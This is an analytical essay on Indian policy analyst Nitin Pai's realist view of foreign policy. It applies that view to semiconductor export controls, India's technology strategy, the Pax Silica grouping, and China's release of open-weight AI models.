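# Nitin Pai's realism applied to technology and artificial intelligence

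## Who Nitin Pai is and what he means by realism

Nitin Pai is an Indian policy analyst who writes a fortnightly column, The Intersection, for the business daily Mint. He co-founded and directs the Takshashila Institution, a policy research and teaching centre in Bengaluru. He studied electrical engineering in Singapore. According to his Takshashila profile, *Nitin Pai*, he then spent more than a decade making technology policy for the Singapore government. In *Where I overstate my case*, an account of his career on his website, he mentions a small part in deregulating Singapore's telecoms industry and rolling out broadband. Between two spells in government, he sold satellite and undersea cable capacity for the operator SingTel. He began writing about public policy on his blog, The Acorn, in 2003, and in 2007 he started Pragati, a monthly magazine that became the precursor of Takshashila.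 He moved back to India in 2012.

Pai is a realist in foreign policy and a liberal in domestic politics. On a page listing his columns, he says that Pax Indica, which he wrote for Yahoo! India in 2010 and 2011, took "a strongly realist line on foreign policy". He also describes himself there as a strong defender of constitutionally protected rights and divided political power. This combination accounts for most of what is distinctive in his work and some of what is doubtful.

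### Realism, and the Indian variety

In international relations, realism is the view that states act mainly on interest and power, and that rules between them rest on power. On this view, a treaty lasts as long as the states strong enough to break it prefer to keep it. *A Uniquely Indian Realism*, a 2010 article by Dhruva Jaishankar for Pragati, gives the textbook version. Sovereign states, each acting as a single unit, face one another in "anarchy", meaning only that no authority stands above them. Self-interest and insecurity drive them to seek more power and safety.

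Jaishankar argued that Indian realists do not quite believe this. They make economic growth the top priority of foreign policy, so they prefer trade and interdependence to isolation. They care, up to a point, whether the other government is a democracy. They also tend to ask whether India gains from a deal, while a textbook realist would ask whether India gains more than its rival. Jaishankar also noted that calling oneself a realist is useful in a debate because it implies that the other side is naive. Pai fits the Indian description much better than the textbook one.

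### The argument of 2022

Soon after Russia invaded Ukraine, Pai laid out his theory at length in *Russia, Ukraine, Foreign Policy* (2022), an episode of Amit Varma's podcast The Seen and the Unseen. The other guest was Pranay Kotasthane, Pai's colleague at Takshashila.

He began with order, which he distinguished from peace. Order exists when states know the rules of the game and generally follow them, as he thinks they did from 1989 to about 2010. It can come from a hegemon, a state strong enough to impose its preferred order on others, as Rome, Britain and the United States once did. The rules then depend on who the hegemon is. Pai's example was a militant vegetarian empire under Varma, in which any country that cooked chicken pulao would become a rogue state. Order can also come from a balance of power, in which several strong states check one another so that none can dictate to the rest.

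Where neither condition holds, the powerful do as they like. Pai quoted the Greek historian Thucydides, whose Athenians threaten the small island of Melos by saying that the strong do what they can and the weak suffer what they must. He added a Hindi proverb that whoever holds the stick owns the buffalo. In Pai's view, this was why Vladimir Putin could invade Ukraine and Xi Jinping could claim half the South China Sea.

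Varma asked whether history really bends toward justice, as Martin Luther King said. Pai found the idea inspiring but doubted it was true, because the hegemon defines what justice means. In a hierarchical society, justice means upholding the hierarchy. Every value system is "arbitrary", he said, in the sense that a particular series of decisions and accidents led to it. If history had gone differently, everyone might now revere an emperor as the son of heaven and think it natural. So people who want their own sense of right and wrong to prevail in the world "have to support it with force". He interpreted American support for democracy and Xi's ambitions for China in the same terms.

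Varma objected that nation states are young and that a few centuries are too little history to support talk of cycles. Pai answered with an idea from his engineering training, that disorder grows by itself and order needs a steady input of energy. In politics, that energy is resources, and someone must have a reason to supply them. A superpower has one because it gains most from the order it upholds, even though others benefit without contributing. Pai faulted Barack Obama for failing to uphold that order. Obama declared a red line in Syria and did nothing when the Syrian government crossed it, which Pai said taught Putin and Xi that they could act. The sequence fits the theory, but it is weak evidence of cause. Pai himself said later in the conversation that Putin had been eyeing Crimea and Ukraine since 2008 or 2009, before the Syrian episode.

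The argument has a larger gap near its start, where Pai did not say whether the present disorder comes from a missing hegemon or a missing balance of power; he thought one could argue either. This matters because someone who blames the missing hegemon should want American primacy restored, while someone who blames the missing balance should want more strong states, including India, and worry less about American decline.

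Pai criticized Europe most harshly. A gas pipeline ties one set of buyers to one seller, so each side can pressure the other, whereas liquefied gas can be shipped from any seller. Russia showed in the late 2000s that it would cut off Ukraine's gas to get its way. European governments still bought more Russian gas through pipelines, including a new one that bypassed Ukraine, and shut nuclear reactors after the Fukushima accident. Pai said India had avoided this dependence by choosing shipped gas over a pipeline from Iran through Pakistan. He has since applied the same reasoning to technology, for example in his 2024 blog column *Power flows from the pins of microchips*.

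The gas story is good advice, but it is hard to reconcile with a theory that states act on interest and power. Europe had been warned and had an interest in heeding the warning, but did the opposite. Pai attributed this to stupidity or, less charitably, to Russian money in democratic politics. Kotasthane added that domestic interests often explain foreign policy better than treating the state as a single actor does. Both may well be right, but either way realism did not predict what these governments would do, and it serves here as a standard for how governments should behave. Much of Pai's writing makes more sense when realism is read as such a standard.

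### Whose interest

Pai differs most from textbook realists in how he defines the national interest. He told Varma that classical realists define it as the survival and security of the state. He and Kotasthane define it as the "happiness, well-being, prosperity of the people". He uses nearly the same words to translate *yogakshema*, a term from Indian philosophy, in the Mercatus Center interview *Nitin Pai on Educating Citizens*. For Pai, then, the power of the state is a means to the people's welfare.

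He acknowledged that this definition is a choice. He accepted political scientist Alexander Wendt's argument that national interests are social constructs, and said that he and Kotasthane, as members of India's elite, had constructed this one. The Constitution limits what the national interest can mean. Its Preamble lists justice, liberty, equality and fraternity, and Pai reads it as making individual freedom and a united India the starting point for any debate, though each generation may reinterpret the interest.

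Varma did not think the Constitution was a secure anchor. He said that Indian society is less liberal than the document, which matters mostly to people like the three of them. Pai replied that statecraft is an elite enterprise and that Indians should be glad of it, because a constitution that mirrored the social norms of 1950 would not have brought in universal suffrage or banned untouchability. This is a fair answer about the past but less reassuring about the present, because an elite that confused the national interest with its own prestige could use the same argument. The only safeguard Pai offered in the conversation was that people should judge elites by their actions and the results.

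### What the power is for

In a June 2018 column for Business Standard, *Foreign policy*, subtitled "Not by Ahimsa alone" (*ahimsa* is non-violence), Pai complained that India's diplomats had come to see using force abroad as inconceivable. His example was the Maldives, whose government was exploiting New Delhi's worries about China to bring in more Chinese influence, while India could not even imagine a military role. He wanted the National Security Council to write a policy on overseas deployments, in secret if necessary, and a joint expeditionary command to take charge of it.

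Pai wanted military capacity as "an insurance against the failure of diplomacy", not for wars in distant places, and thought force should remain the last and least preferred instrument of statecraft. He favoured a new command partly because structure creates "stakeholders and vested interests", and he wanted soldiers with a stake in regions beyond the neighbourhood. The problem is that an organisation with such a stake may also come to want to use its forces, and Pai did not discuss how the government would restrain it. He was still interested in hard power in October 2024, when he titled a column *India must sharply boost its military strength*.

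*India's Path to Power*, a strategy report that Pai wrote with Aiyar, Khilnani and five others, gives a broader account of power. The group met from May 2020 to September 2021. All eight endorsed the report's basic principles, though not necessarily every line, so it is a better guide to the positions Pai accepted than to how he would phrase them. They name two enduring objectives, protecting India's sovereignty and the well-being of its citizens. They trace India's influence abroad to "the power of its example", which depends on economic growth, social inclusion, political democracy and a broadly liberal constitutional order. They thought all of these looked shaky. They therefore count majoritarian politics and weakened courts and parliament as strategic losses, and conclude that India itself is what can hold the country back.

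Aiyar and colleagues, including Pai, call the pursuit of strategic autonomy, a state's ability to make its own choices without being coerced through its dependencies, "ever more necessary". Pai sounded less convinced a few months later, when he told Varma that the idea confused him. He said that when its champions are asked why India needs strategic autonomy, they answer that it needs autonomy in order to have autonomy. He suspected that the phrase let them avoid admitting how far India's values and interests were converging with the West's. The two positions are compatible only if autonomy serves a further purpose, which on Pai's definition would have to be the welfare of Indians.

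His more recent argument against a tilt towards China does not rely on shared values, which were prominent in his 2022 reasoning. Some Indians argued for the tilt after relations with Washington soured in 2025. In *Creative conservatism can make our foreign policy more effective*, Pai (2025) conceded that India had become more dependent on the United States than the United States was on India, but he still rejected the tilt for three reasons. America has what India needs for its development and will trade, albeit with tariffs, while China wants only to export finished goods. Beijing would accept India's tilt only on its own terms. India and China also have unresolved boundary disputes.

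### Can a realist prefer liberal democracy?

Pai writes on his website that individual liberty, free markets and reason offer the best prescription for a just society. This seems hard to reconcile with the view that every value system is an accident of history and that justice is whatever the hegemon declares it to be.

The two fit together if his remark about hegemons describes the strong as deciding what passes for justice but leaves open whether they are right. Pai seems to have meant it this way, since after describing the Chinese idea of justice as hierarchy, he added that this "doesn't mean that you and I agree that that is actually justice". The accidental origin of a belief doesn't count against it either, because people often come to true beliefs through accidents of upbringing.

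His judgments on the war also make sense only on this reading. He granted that Washington had overlooked Russian sensitivities when it drew former Soviet republics towards the West, but he asked what use independence was to Lithuania or Ukraine if they could not choose their own alliances. A strict follower of the Athenians at Melos would not have raised the question. He also held Putin morally responsible for what ordinary Russians suffered under sanctions. These are moral judgments that he did not derive from the distribution of power.

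Pai has little argument for someone who starts from different values. He offered one, that people who have tasted freedom do not willingly go back, but called it a hypothesis that nobody can conclusively prove. Beyond that, his theory leaves strength to settle the contest between liberal and hierarchical values, which gives nobody a reason to think the winning values are right.

### Does realism excuse the decay it describes?

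In a February 2026 Indian Express column, *From a book on authoritarianism, lessons on 'realism' for India*, the political theorist Pratap Bhanu Mehta attacked realism on different grounds (summarised in Vision IAS, 2026). The book is *The Captive Mind*, in which the Polish writer Czesław Miłosz used the image of a pill to explain how intellectuals talk themselves into submitting to power. Mehta was criticising a school of thought, not Pai. A rejoinder in The Leaflet, *Is 'Realism' to blame for the escalating global conflict?*, lists his charges, including that realism is hostile to morality, treats power as truth, helps people adapt to new imperial realities and recommends a policy of "suck up, kick down". On this view, people who keep explaining that the powerful act as they please end up helping them.

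Realists have often cared a good deal about order and its rules. Richard Betts, an American political scientist, points out in *Realism Is an Attitude, Not a Doctrine* that Henry Kissinger put great emphasis on legitimacy and multilateral institutions, such as the Concert of Europe, the nineteenth-century arrangement among the great powers. *Richard Betts Examines Realism in Theory and in Practice*, a notice of the essay from his institute, SIWPS, describes the moral principles behind realist thought as consequentialist, which means judging actions by their results. A realist of this kind explains why rules fail so that somebody will maintain them.

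Pai belongs with these realists. He told Varma that Jawaharlal Nehru, India's first prime minister, used moral argument in the 1950s because India had little else, and that it won the country outsized influence. That influence began to crumble, Pai said, when India would not speak forcefully against the Soviet invasion of Hungary. He was criticizing India's deference to the Soviet Union, and by 2024 he was also writing that the West's disregard for global norms endangered the world.

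Part of Mehta's charge still holds despite the reply. In the same conversation, Pai said that India, as a smaller power, can free ride on an order that others maintain and need not treat Ukraine as its business. He was describing India's position more than praising it, but this is the kind of accommodation Mehta has in mind. Free riding also undercuts a balance of power, one of Pai's own two routes to order. That balance needs several strong states willing to take on the burden of checking the others, and a rising India that kept free riding would not be one of them.

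## Technology as a source of state power, and how India should build it

Land, sea routes, gunpowder, factories and nuclear weapons have all been sources of power at various times. In a 2024 Mint column, Pai added semiconductor chips to the list, "at least in the eyes of world leaders and top policymakers". The qualification is sensible, since governments that believe chips are a source of power will fight over them whether or not they are right.

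### How control of chips becomes power over a rival

Pai was explaining the export controls that the United States had been tightening on China since the summer of 2022. Data, algorithms and intellectual property are abstract, he wrote, but chips are physical, and nearly every other product depends on them. He called chips "zero-sum goods in a massively non-zero sum economy", meaning that one side must do without whatever the other side holds. A government that keeps them from a rival therefore slows the rival's whole economy as well as its army. The US national security adviser had justified the controls by pointing to advanced weapons and mass surveillance, but Pai considered the military rationale narrow and thought the real purpose was to contain a competitor by slowing its whole economy.

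All of this only works when few firms make a part, because a buyer refused by one of fifty firms would go to another. Some parts of the chip industry have very few suppliers. Pranay Kotasthane, who wrote *When the Chips Are Down* with Abhiram Manchi, listed several examples in *Investigating the Potential of Pax Silica* (2026), an interview on the Takshashila website. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. Three companies hold about 97 per cent of the market for chip design software. Taiwan has had about 80 per cent of the world's revenue from making chips under contract.

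These companies are in the United States or in countries it can pressure. According to Pai, Washington pressed Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany to withhold manufacturing equipment, critical parts, raw materials and even service contracts. Service contracts matter because a factory cannot run for long without repairs to its machines.

In an earlier Mint column on containment (2023), Pai wrote that the damage would grow with time, because China was already a couple of generations behind in an industry where being late to market is costly. Beijing could put more money and people into catching up, but its competitor would keep advancing. He thought the controls could set China back by as much as a decade, and he expected the United States to continue them because they hurt China.

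Pai's evidence that the chip controls hurt China was partly diplomatic. When Xi Jinping met Joe Biden in San Francisco in November 2023, he was unusually conciliatory and went home with very little. Pai counted the controls among the causes, along with China's weak economy, Xi's sacking of his own appointees and the coalitions forming against Beijing. He quoted the journalist David Sanger as saying that Xi protested longest and loudest about chips. That makes Pai's reading plausible, but how strongly Xi complained is a poor measure of how much harm the controls did.

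China is still behind in chipmaking, but it has moved faster than Pai's March 2024 column suggested. He wrote then that Chinese industry would at best be capable of 14-nanometre chips that year (a smaller number means a more advanced chip). He excluded Huawei's 7-nanometre processors because their makers had used Western equipment bought before the sanctions. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, August 2026) mentions a 5-nanometre process at the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, though with rumours that only about 30 per cent of the output is usable.

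Pai also wrote in 2023 that Beijing had little to retaliate with beyond restricting some rare earth exports. Three years later, Kotasthane cited China's restrictions on critical minerals and the American chip controls as examples of the same kind of statecraft. By his own reasoning, Pai should have taken minerals more seriously, since they too are physical, scarce and hard to replace quickly.

He was more cautious about how long denial can last. He wrote that how much anyone gets out of a chip depends partly on how they use it, so better algorithms and computing methods could give China another route. He expected the industry to split over a decade into two systems that diverge sharply at the cutting edge, with many suppliers below that level serving both if their governments let them.

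Pai argued that no country has built a chip industry without massive government support, and that none, including China before Xi, has done so while at odds with the United States. He therefore approved of India's subsidies for basic manufacturing and wanted New Delhi to make more use of East Asian supply chains.

### High-tech geopolitics and the doctrine of 2022

Takshashila calls the study of technology as a field of rivalry between states "high-tech geopolitics". Its *High-Tech Geopolitics Programme* covers artificial intelligence, semiconductors, strategic minerals, open technology and advanced computing from the standpoint of India's national interest. Kotasthane chairs the programme and Pai is on the team. In June 2022, Takshashila set out its general principles in *A Techno-Strategic Doctrine for India*, a two-page list written as if for the Indian government to adopt. The document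 has no named author, so it is evidence of Takshashila's position and only indirectly of Pai's.

Takshashila's doctrine describes technology as an important element of national power, but also as "a means to bring peace and prosperity to all Indian citizens". This is close to Pai's definition of the national interest as the people's well-being. The doctrine's five objectives fit that definition less well, since making India a major power comes first and empowering citizens and safeguarding their constitutional rights comes last. The order may not reflect priority, but the doctrine has no rule for cases where these two objectives conflict, and one of its ten approaches is to acquire top-tier capabilities for information warfare.

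Takshashila's approaches begin with human capital, which it calls India's biggest strength. It wants India to maintain the largest talent pool in every technological sector, and it wants people, knowledge and capital to move freely across borders. A government worried about brain drain might object to combining these goals. The argument for doing so is that India gains more from foreign knowledge and investment than it would from keeping its engineers at home. That is probably right for a country that still has to import most advanced technology.

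In this doctrine, India protects its strategic autonomy through open technologies, meaning software, hardware designs, data, standards and networks that anyone may use and build on. A foreign supplier can cancel a licence for proprietary design software, but it's much harder to take back something that is already public. Kotasthane's example is RISC-V, an open standard for the basic instructions that a processor carries out. Indian engineers can design chips with it without first buying into a proprietary architecture, which lowers the cost of entry. *Embedded Rivalry* (2022), from the New Delhi defence think tank MP-IDSA, reaches a similar conclusion through a different argument. It argues that if the world divides into an American and a Chinese technological system, countries in between will face pressure to choose, and India could use the size of its market to strengthen open-source systems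 instead.

Openness gives less protection than this suggests. Pai himself warned in 2024 that even open-source technologies had become risky, citing what he called Washington's unwise moves against the RISC-V ecosystem. An Indian company using a free processor architecture would also still need access to advanced manufacturing to turn its designs into chips.

The doctrine also calls for strong links with states that share India's interests and values and whose economies complement its own. Pai had already developed this idea in more detail.

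### Self-sufficiency, bubbles of trust and atmashakti

Pai's account of the chip controls could be read as a case for self-sufficiency. If dependence lets others put pressure on a country, the country should make everything important itself. Chowdhry (2025) warned in *Tech sovereignty is a must* that India remained critically dependent on foreign digital technology and could become a "digital colony". Prime Minister Narendra Modi said at a chip plant's groundbreaking in February 2026 that India had to become self-reliant in chip manufacturing. *India Will Become Aatmnirbhar in Chip Manufacturing* (2026), a report of the speech in the government magazine New India Samachar, added that India would then no longer depend on others for modern equipment.

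In *A Middle Path to Economic Cooperation*, a 2021 proposal for an Australian technology conference called the Sydney Dialogue, Pai described the pursuit of technological sovereignty as "a self-defeating exercise". He argued that no single country can replicate what the whole world invents, so one that tries will fall behind and end up weaker. He added that inward-looking policies tend to perpetuate themselves. In Kotasthane's account of chip subsidies, for example, factories built where costs are high produce expensive chips, and their owners then ask for more subsidies to keep the factories running.

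China complicates the argument because it has made real progress under pressure. But it has spent enormous sums, and it had little choice once the United States cut it off from technology. India has far less money than China and still has a choice.

Pai's alternative was the bubble of trust, a zone of deep economic and technological openness among states that trust one another because their values and interests converge. He proposed it for the Quad (Australia, India, Japan and the United States). He thought exchange among the four would be worthwhile because they had different strengths, the United States in intellectual property, Japan in high-value manufacturing, Australia in niches such as quantum computing and India in human capital. The bubble would begin with the information industries, from semiconductors to online content, and then grow as other suitable countries joined. Starting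 with those industries would spare the members the long negotiations of an ordinary trade agreement.

He called this a middle path between technological sovereignty and laissez-faire globalisation, which in his view had let China sell freely in open markets while keeping its own information sector closed. He did not want to replace China as a trading partner. In a shorter version for The Hindu, he noted that each Quad country imported more from China than from the other three combined.

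Atmashakti, or "self-strength", is a more recent idea in Pai's published work. Kotasthane and colleagues, Pai among them, define it as building capability in a few selected segments instead of seeking full self-sufficiency. The term, which isn't Pai's alone, plays on *atmanirbharta*, the government's word for self-reliance. An article in the magazine India's World is titled *Tech Atmashakti, Not Tech Atmanirbharta*. The reasoning is that a country cannot remove its dependence on others but can make others depend on it. For chips, Takshashila's *Siliconpolitik* project recommends using India's advantage in design to occupy strategic points in the supply chain. The government's own think tank, NITI Aayog, comes close to this view in the foreword to its roadmap, *Future of India Semiconductor Industry* (2026), which accepts that India "cannot do everything at once" and should concentrate on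 a few areas, such as design or advanced packaging.

Applied to chips, the three ideas lead to different policies and leave India exposed in different places.

| Answer | What India would do about chips | Where it would remain exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Self-sufficiency | Subsidise every stage at home, from materials and design software to advanced factories | High costs for decades, and foreign machines until it could build its own |
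| Bubble of trust | Share research with Quad partners, get preferential access to their design tools and strengthen intellectual property protection | A partner that changes its policy |
| Atmashakti | Build Indian-owned design firms and a few other specialities, and buy the rest from several suppliers | A cut-off in anything it had chosen not to make |

A government could combine atmashakti with a bubble of trust, since atmashakti concerns what India makes and the bubble concerns whom it relies on for the rest. But Pai's emphasis has shifted. In 2021 he wanted India to bind itself closely to the United States and two of its allies. In 2026 he and his co-authors advised India to avoid dependence on any single source, "Chinese or American". That advice was about AI models and may not carry over fully to chips, but it would have looked odd in the 2021 proposal.

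### Trust after the rupture of 2025

Successive US presidents since Bill Clinton had drawn closer to India, and the strategic analyst Brahma Chellaney, in Open's *The End of a Romance*, puts the high point in Donald Trump's first term. After Trump returned to office in January 2025, the relationship deteriorated sharply, with India singled out for tariffs. This was especially awkward for Pai, who recalls in a column excerpted on Takshashila's *Commentary* page that he spent the mid-2000s arguing that India should shift decisively towards the United States.

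In the December 2025 column that rejected a tilt to China, Pai also found other potential partners limited. A partnership with Russia would constrain India's ties with Germany, France and Britain even after the war in Ukraine, and regional conflicts would constrain its ties in West Asia. That left the United States, which by his own account India depended on more than the United States depended on India. This dependence is a reason to keep dealing with Washington but hardly a reason to trust it, and by the logic of his chip columns it is also a cause for worry.

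The next few months seemed to support his view. In December 2025 the US State Department announced Pax Silica, a group meant to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and models. India was not included. In *Pax Silica Minus India* (2025), Kotasthane guessed that the tariff dispute was the cause and that India had probably declined to join until Washington addressed it. He predicted that India would eventually join, since nearly every large chip design company has a centre there. The American envoy invited India in January, and India signed on 20 February 2026, during an AI summit in New Delhi.

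So the common interest in technology survived a bad year, and Kotasthane deserves credit for his forecast, which came true within about ten weeks. But if he was right about the cause, membership was something to bargain over, the opposite of what Pai hoped for from a bubble. The founding list also included the United Arab Emirates, a federation of monarchies, so shared liberal values are not a condition of entry. Pax Silica brings together states with useful capabilities and a common wariness of China.

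Indian opinion on joining Pax Silica was divided. Desai (2026), in *India must remain strategically autonomous in the Pax Silica framework*, accepted that membership would speed up access to advanced technology but warned of "embedded asymmetries" in a system anchored in the United States. Kotasthane was more hopeful, arguing that interdependence is not a strategic vulnerability as long as the supply chain lies mainly among trusted partners. But he had doubts about execution because the plan contained little policy and Taiwan was missing.

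Pai's argument about interdependence assumes that India can trust its partners, which events in 2025 put in doubt. Trusting a partner normally means relying on it even when it could gain by letting you down. If trust is only a convergence of interests, it disappears when the interests diverge, which is when India would need it. Pai's 2021 proposal partly answered this problem, because it also rested on things that change slowly: common values, faith in one another's courts and trust between citizens. But India and the United States were both still democracies with independent courts in 2025, and this did not stop the tariffs.

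Takshashila has since published *The Compass and the Weathervane* (2026), which sorts countries separately by how far they share India's values and how much they matter to its core interests. For a country that matters a great deal but shares few of those values, it recommends keeping up strategic ties while openly calling out violations. This approach is more realistic than the bubble, which had no place for an indispensable partner that India could not trust.

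Mutual need seems to have preserved India's access in 2026. By Kotasthane's figures, India has about 20 per cent of the world's chip design engineers, and they work on nearly 3,000 chips a year. He thinks that if Indian talent came to dominate the industry, India would no longer need to worry about depending on other countries for chips. But a scarce input gives a state power only if the state can withhold it. New Delhi would have to stop its own engineers from working for American companies, which would go against the free movement that Takshashila's doctrine recommends and hurt the Indians whose prosperity Pai puts first. Washington accepted losses to its own industry when it cut off China, so India might do the same in an emergency. But American companies owned much of the technology they were withholding, while Indian companies own little of the intellectual property in the chips that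 Indian engineers design. Kotasthane himself warns that the countries where this intellectual property is registered could use it to restrict India.

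## How Pai reads the competition over AI models

Pai argues that a government gains power over chips by withholding something scarce. This argument needs changing before it fits AI models, because a chip in one country's data centre is unavailable to every other country, while anyone can copy a model once its developer has put it on the internet. Pai turned to models soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025.

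In his Mint column *India Can Play a Role in Shaping How AI Diffuses Through Society*, Pai (2025) wrote that DeepSeek had exposed the American industry's "extravagant claims of unsurmountable supremacy". He said anyone with above-average computer skills could now hope to run a model close to the state of the art. He concluded that value would move much sooner than expected from building AI to diffusion, its spread across firms, government and society. Like electricity, AI changes every sector, and he thought early adopters could stay ahead for a long time because their gains compound. So he wanted strategists to attend to how India adopts AI "as much as how India builds it", and he thought public policy could influence its spread.

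American companies still have the best models, but their lead is now only months, so Pai was right that the field had opened up. Running a leading open model has become harder than he suggested, because the largest have around a trillion parameters and need a server full of expensive chips. His point about compounding also works against a country that mostly uses AI. If early users pull ahead, the companies that build the models have an advantage as users too, since their own staff work with each model before anyone else can.

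### Open weights

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights so that anyone can download, run and adapt the model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their best models private and charge for access, often through an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to the developer's servers. An open-weight model is not necessarily open source, because the usual definition of open source also requires information about the training data. None of the sixteen notable open releases covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with the full data recipe.

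Chinese companies lead in open weights. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?*, by Kotasthane, Pai and others, cites traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models. The share going to Chinese open models rose from 1.2 per cent in late 2024 to nearly 30 per cent a year later. Users had also downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than a billion times and built over 200,000 variants. OpenRouter attracts developers who compare models, so its traffic probably overstates China's share of all AI use.

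Releasing open-weight models is also puzzling, because training a leading one costs about $200 million by the estimate Kotasthane and colleagues use, and a company can hardly charge for weights that anyone can download. Kotasthane and colleagues offer five explanations and think several apply at once.

### Why Chinese companies give models away

The simplest explanation is that the models cost less than they appear to. Kotasthane and colleagues cite DeepSeek's figure of $294,000 for training R1, from a 2025 article in Nature, and contrast it with the hundreds of millions that American labs reportedly spend. The comparison is misleading because the $294,000 covers only the further training that turned DeepSeek-V3, a base model the company already had, into R1. DeepSeek had separately put V3's final training run at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier experiments, so by its own figures the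 two stages together cost about twenty times the quoted sum.

Chinese labs may still spend much less than American ones. Kai-Fu Lee, who founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI, estimates that their training budgets are less than a tenth of those at the leading American companies. One reason is efficient design. DeepSeek's models use only a fraction of their parameters for any given query, a method the company refined while American export controls kept it from getting the best chips. Another is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, avoiding much of the cost of developing the same abilities itself.

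OpenAI and Anthropic have both accused Chinese firms of distilling their models on a large scale. In July 2026, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that Moonshot AI had distilled Anthropic's Fable to build its Kimi K3 model. Kotasthane and colleagues add that Kimi K3 sometimes identifies itself as Claude, which they treat as a hint. It isn't proof, since a model could pick up the habit from Claude's writing on the public internet. If distillation explains much of the saving, Chinese labs can follow at low cost, but leading would cost them more.

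Prestige is another motive. DeepSeek's release wiped roughly $1 trillion off American technology stocks and showed other countries that they had an alternative to American suppliers. Kotasthane and colleagues find no evidence that the Chinese state was involved in the breakthrough. They think Beijing saw the world's reaction and then adopted openness as a way to gain influence. In July 2026 Xi Jinping announced a 29-country body for AI cooperation and promised developing countries 5,000 training places.

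Free models also hurt American labs, which pay for research partly by charging for access. A free model can do this without being the best, as long as it is good enough for most commercial work. In 2024, before Moonshot opened its Kimi models, its founder Yang Zhilin said that if he had a leading model, giving it away would probably be irrational, and that laggards were the ones who might do so. This is the most realist remark in the paper, and it implies that Chinese companies will be less willing to give models away as they catch up.

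The other two explanations concern money. Capital controls and state-dominated banks keep household savings in China, where the government can direct them cheaply to favoured industries. The government has put more than $150 billion into semiconductors since 2014, and provinces pay 20 to 50 per cent of some companies' bills for training compute. Cheap capital draws in too many competitors, as it did in solar panels, and they drive prices towards zero. By early 2026, companies had registered 820 language models with the regulator.

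Finally, free models increase demand for things China sells, such as cloud computing and energy equipment. Alibaba's cloud revenue grew 34 per cent in the year to the September 2025 quarter, which Kotasthane and colleagues attribute in significant part to developers running Qwen on its servers. They also cite a US congressional commission's report that models deployed in Chinese factories generate industrial data for improving later models, a process that American chip controls do little to stop.

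Some of these explanations conflict. If training is cheap, state capital matters less, and if companies are overinvesting in a rush, nobody needs to have planned the result. Kotasthane and colleagues accept this and call the policy overdetermined, meaning it has more reasons than it needs and should survive the loss of one. But the list fits so many kinds of behaviour that it is hard to see what would have counted against it. It also gives firms a larger role than Pai's realism would suggest. Only the prestige motive is mainly about the state, and even there Beijing took advantage of what a company had done for its own reasons.

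### The explanation they reject

Some observers think Chinese labs publish weights because they lack the chips to serve customers themselves. Training a model takes a fixed number of chips for weeks or months, but serving it takes more chips as the number of users grows. Serving a popular model can take ten to a hundred times as many chips as training it did. A lab short of chips might therefore publish its weights so that users can run the model on their own hardware.

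Kotasthane and colleagues reply that China has spare capacity to serve models and that older chips can do this work. They also point out that Alibaba has the most computing power in China and releases the most open models, while smaller companies often tried to charge for access first. Meta also published weights, though it had one of the world's largest collections of chips and faced no export controls.

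This shows that a company can release open models without being short of chips, but a shortage could still be a reason for DeepSeek or Moonshot to do so. Alibaba sells cloud computing, so it has a reason to give models away that a pure model developer lacks. The paper also mentions pressure on Chinese cloud providers to raise their prices for AI computing, which is odd in a market with too much capacity. Its more modest conclusion, that a shortage of chips for running models is at most a secondary factor, is easier to accept.

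### When China might stop

Kotasthane and colleagues expect Beijing to begin restricting open models gradually in about late 2028, after three thresholds have been crossed roughly in sequence.

The industry must first shrink from hundreds of developers to between five and eight large ones, because the government can coordinate five companies but not seven hundred. They think this is under way and that American chip controls are speeding it up by making training more expensive for weaker firms. The next requirement, which they expect to take another 12 to 18 months, is that foreign customers become so reliant on Chinese cloud services that leaving would be costly. Lastly, developers outside China must be producing enough good open models to keep pushing prices down on their own. Further Chinese releases would then do little more damage to American labs.

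The date depends heavily on this last condition, which they call the most uncertain. The condition is also hard to reconcile with their account of what China would gain. They argue that restriction gives Beijing leverage only if other countries' labs are slow to replace what it withholds, but this condition requires those labs to be doing well already. By the time all the conditions are met, Beijing would have little leverage except over customers tied to Chinese cloud services.

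If Chinese labs stopped releasing their models, an Indian company running a downloaded copy could keep using it but would not get the next version. If labs elsewhere matched that version within a few months, the company would switch, and the cloud business that Alibaba hoped for would go to Amazon or Microsoft. If they took 12 to 18 months, the company would have to fall behind, pay for access or accept Beijing's terms. Kotasthane and colleagues think developing countries that had built on Chinese models would be the most exposed.

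Using data from the evaluation group METR, Mozilla finds that the length of task that leading closed models can complete doubles about every 5.5 months. If the withheld models improved at that pace, a three-month delay would leave the Indian company with a model that handled tasks roughly two-thirds as long as the best Chinese one could. With a 12-month delay, the Chinese model would handle tasks four to five times as long as the Indian company's could, and with an 18-month delay, nearly ten times as long.

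Current evidence supports the short delay. Kotasthane and colleagues estimate that China is about six months behind the United States. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026) measures an open model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached its score on a common index. On 3 December 2026 the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The lag was 64 days when its weights were released a month earlier, and it grows daily until the next release. Mozilla estimates a lag of about 4.4 months. The Raschka and Mozilla estimates compare open models with closed ones, so the gap between the two countries could be smaller if a Chinese company has a better closed model. It could also be larger, because American labs have stronger models that they have not released.

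The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, which puts it about three months behind Kimi. If American open labs progressed as fast as the closed ones did between those two scores, they could replace a withheld Chinese model in about three months. However, Amazon had published Ergo's weights only two days before Raschka's comparison, and one release is not enough to show that American companies will keep publishing. American developers also learn from Chinese open models, so losing access to them could slow American progress.

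### Beijing's draft of October 2026

China moved sooner than the paper predicted. On 16 October 2026, ten weeks after the paper appeared, the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's list of prohibited and restricted technology exports. The draft was open for comment until 15 November. According to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs*, the only duty that applied immediately was to register exports of the listed technologies.

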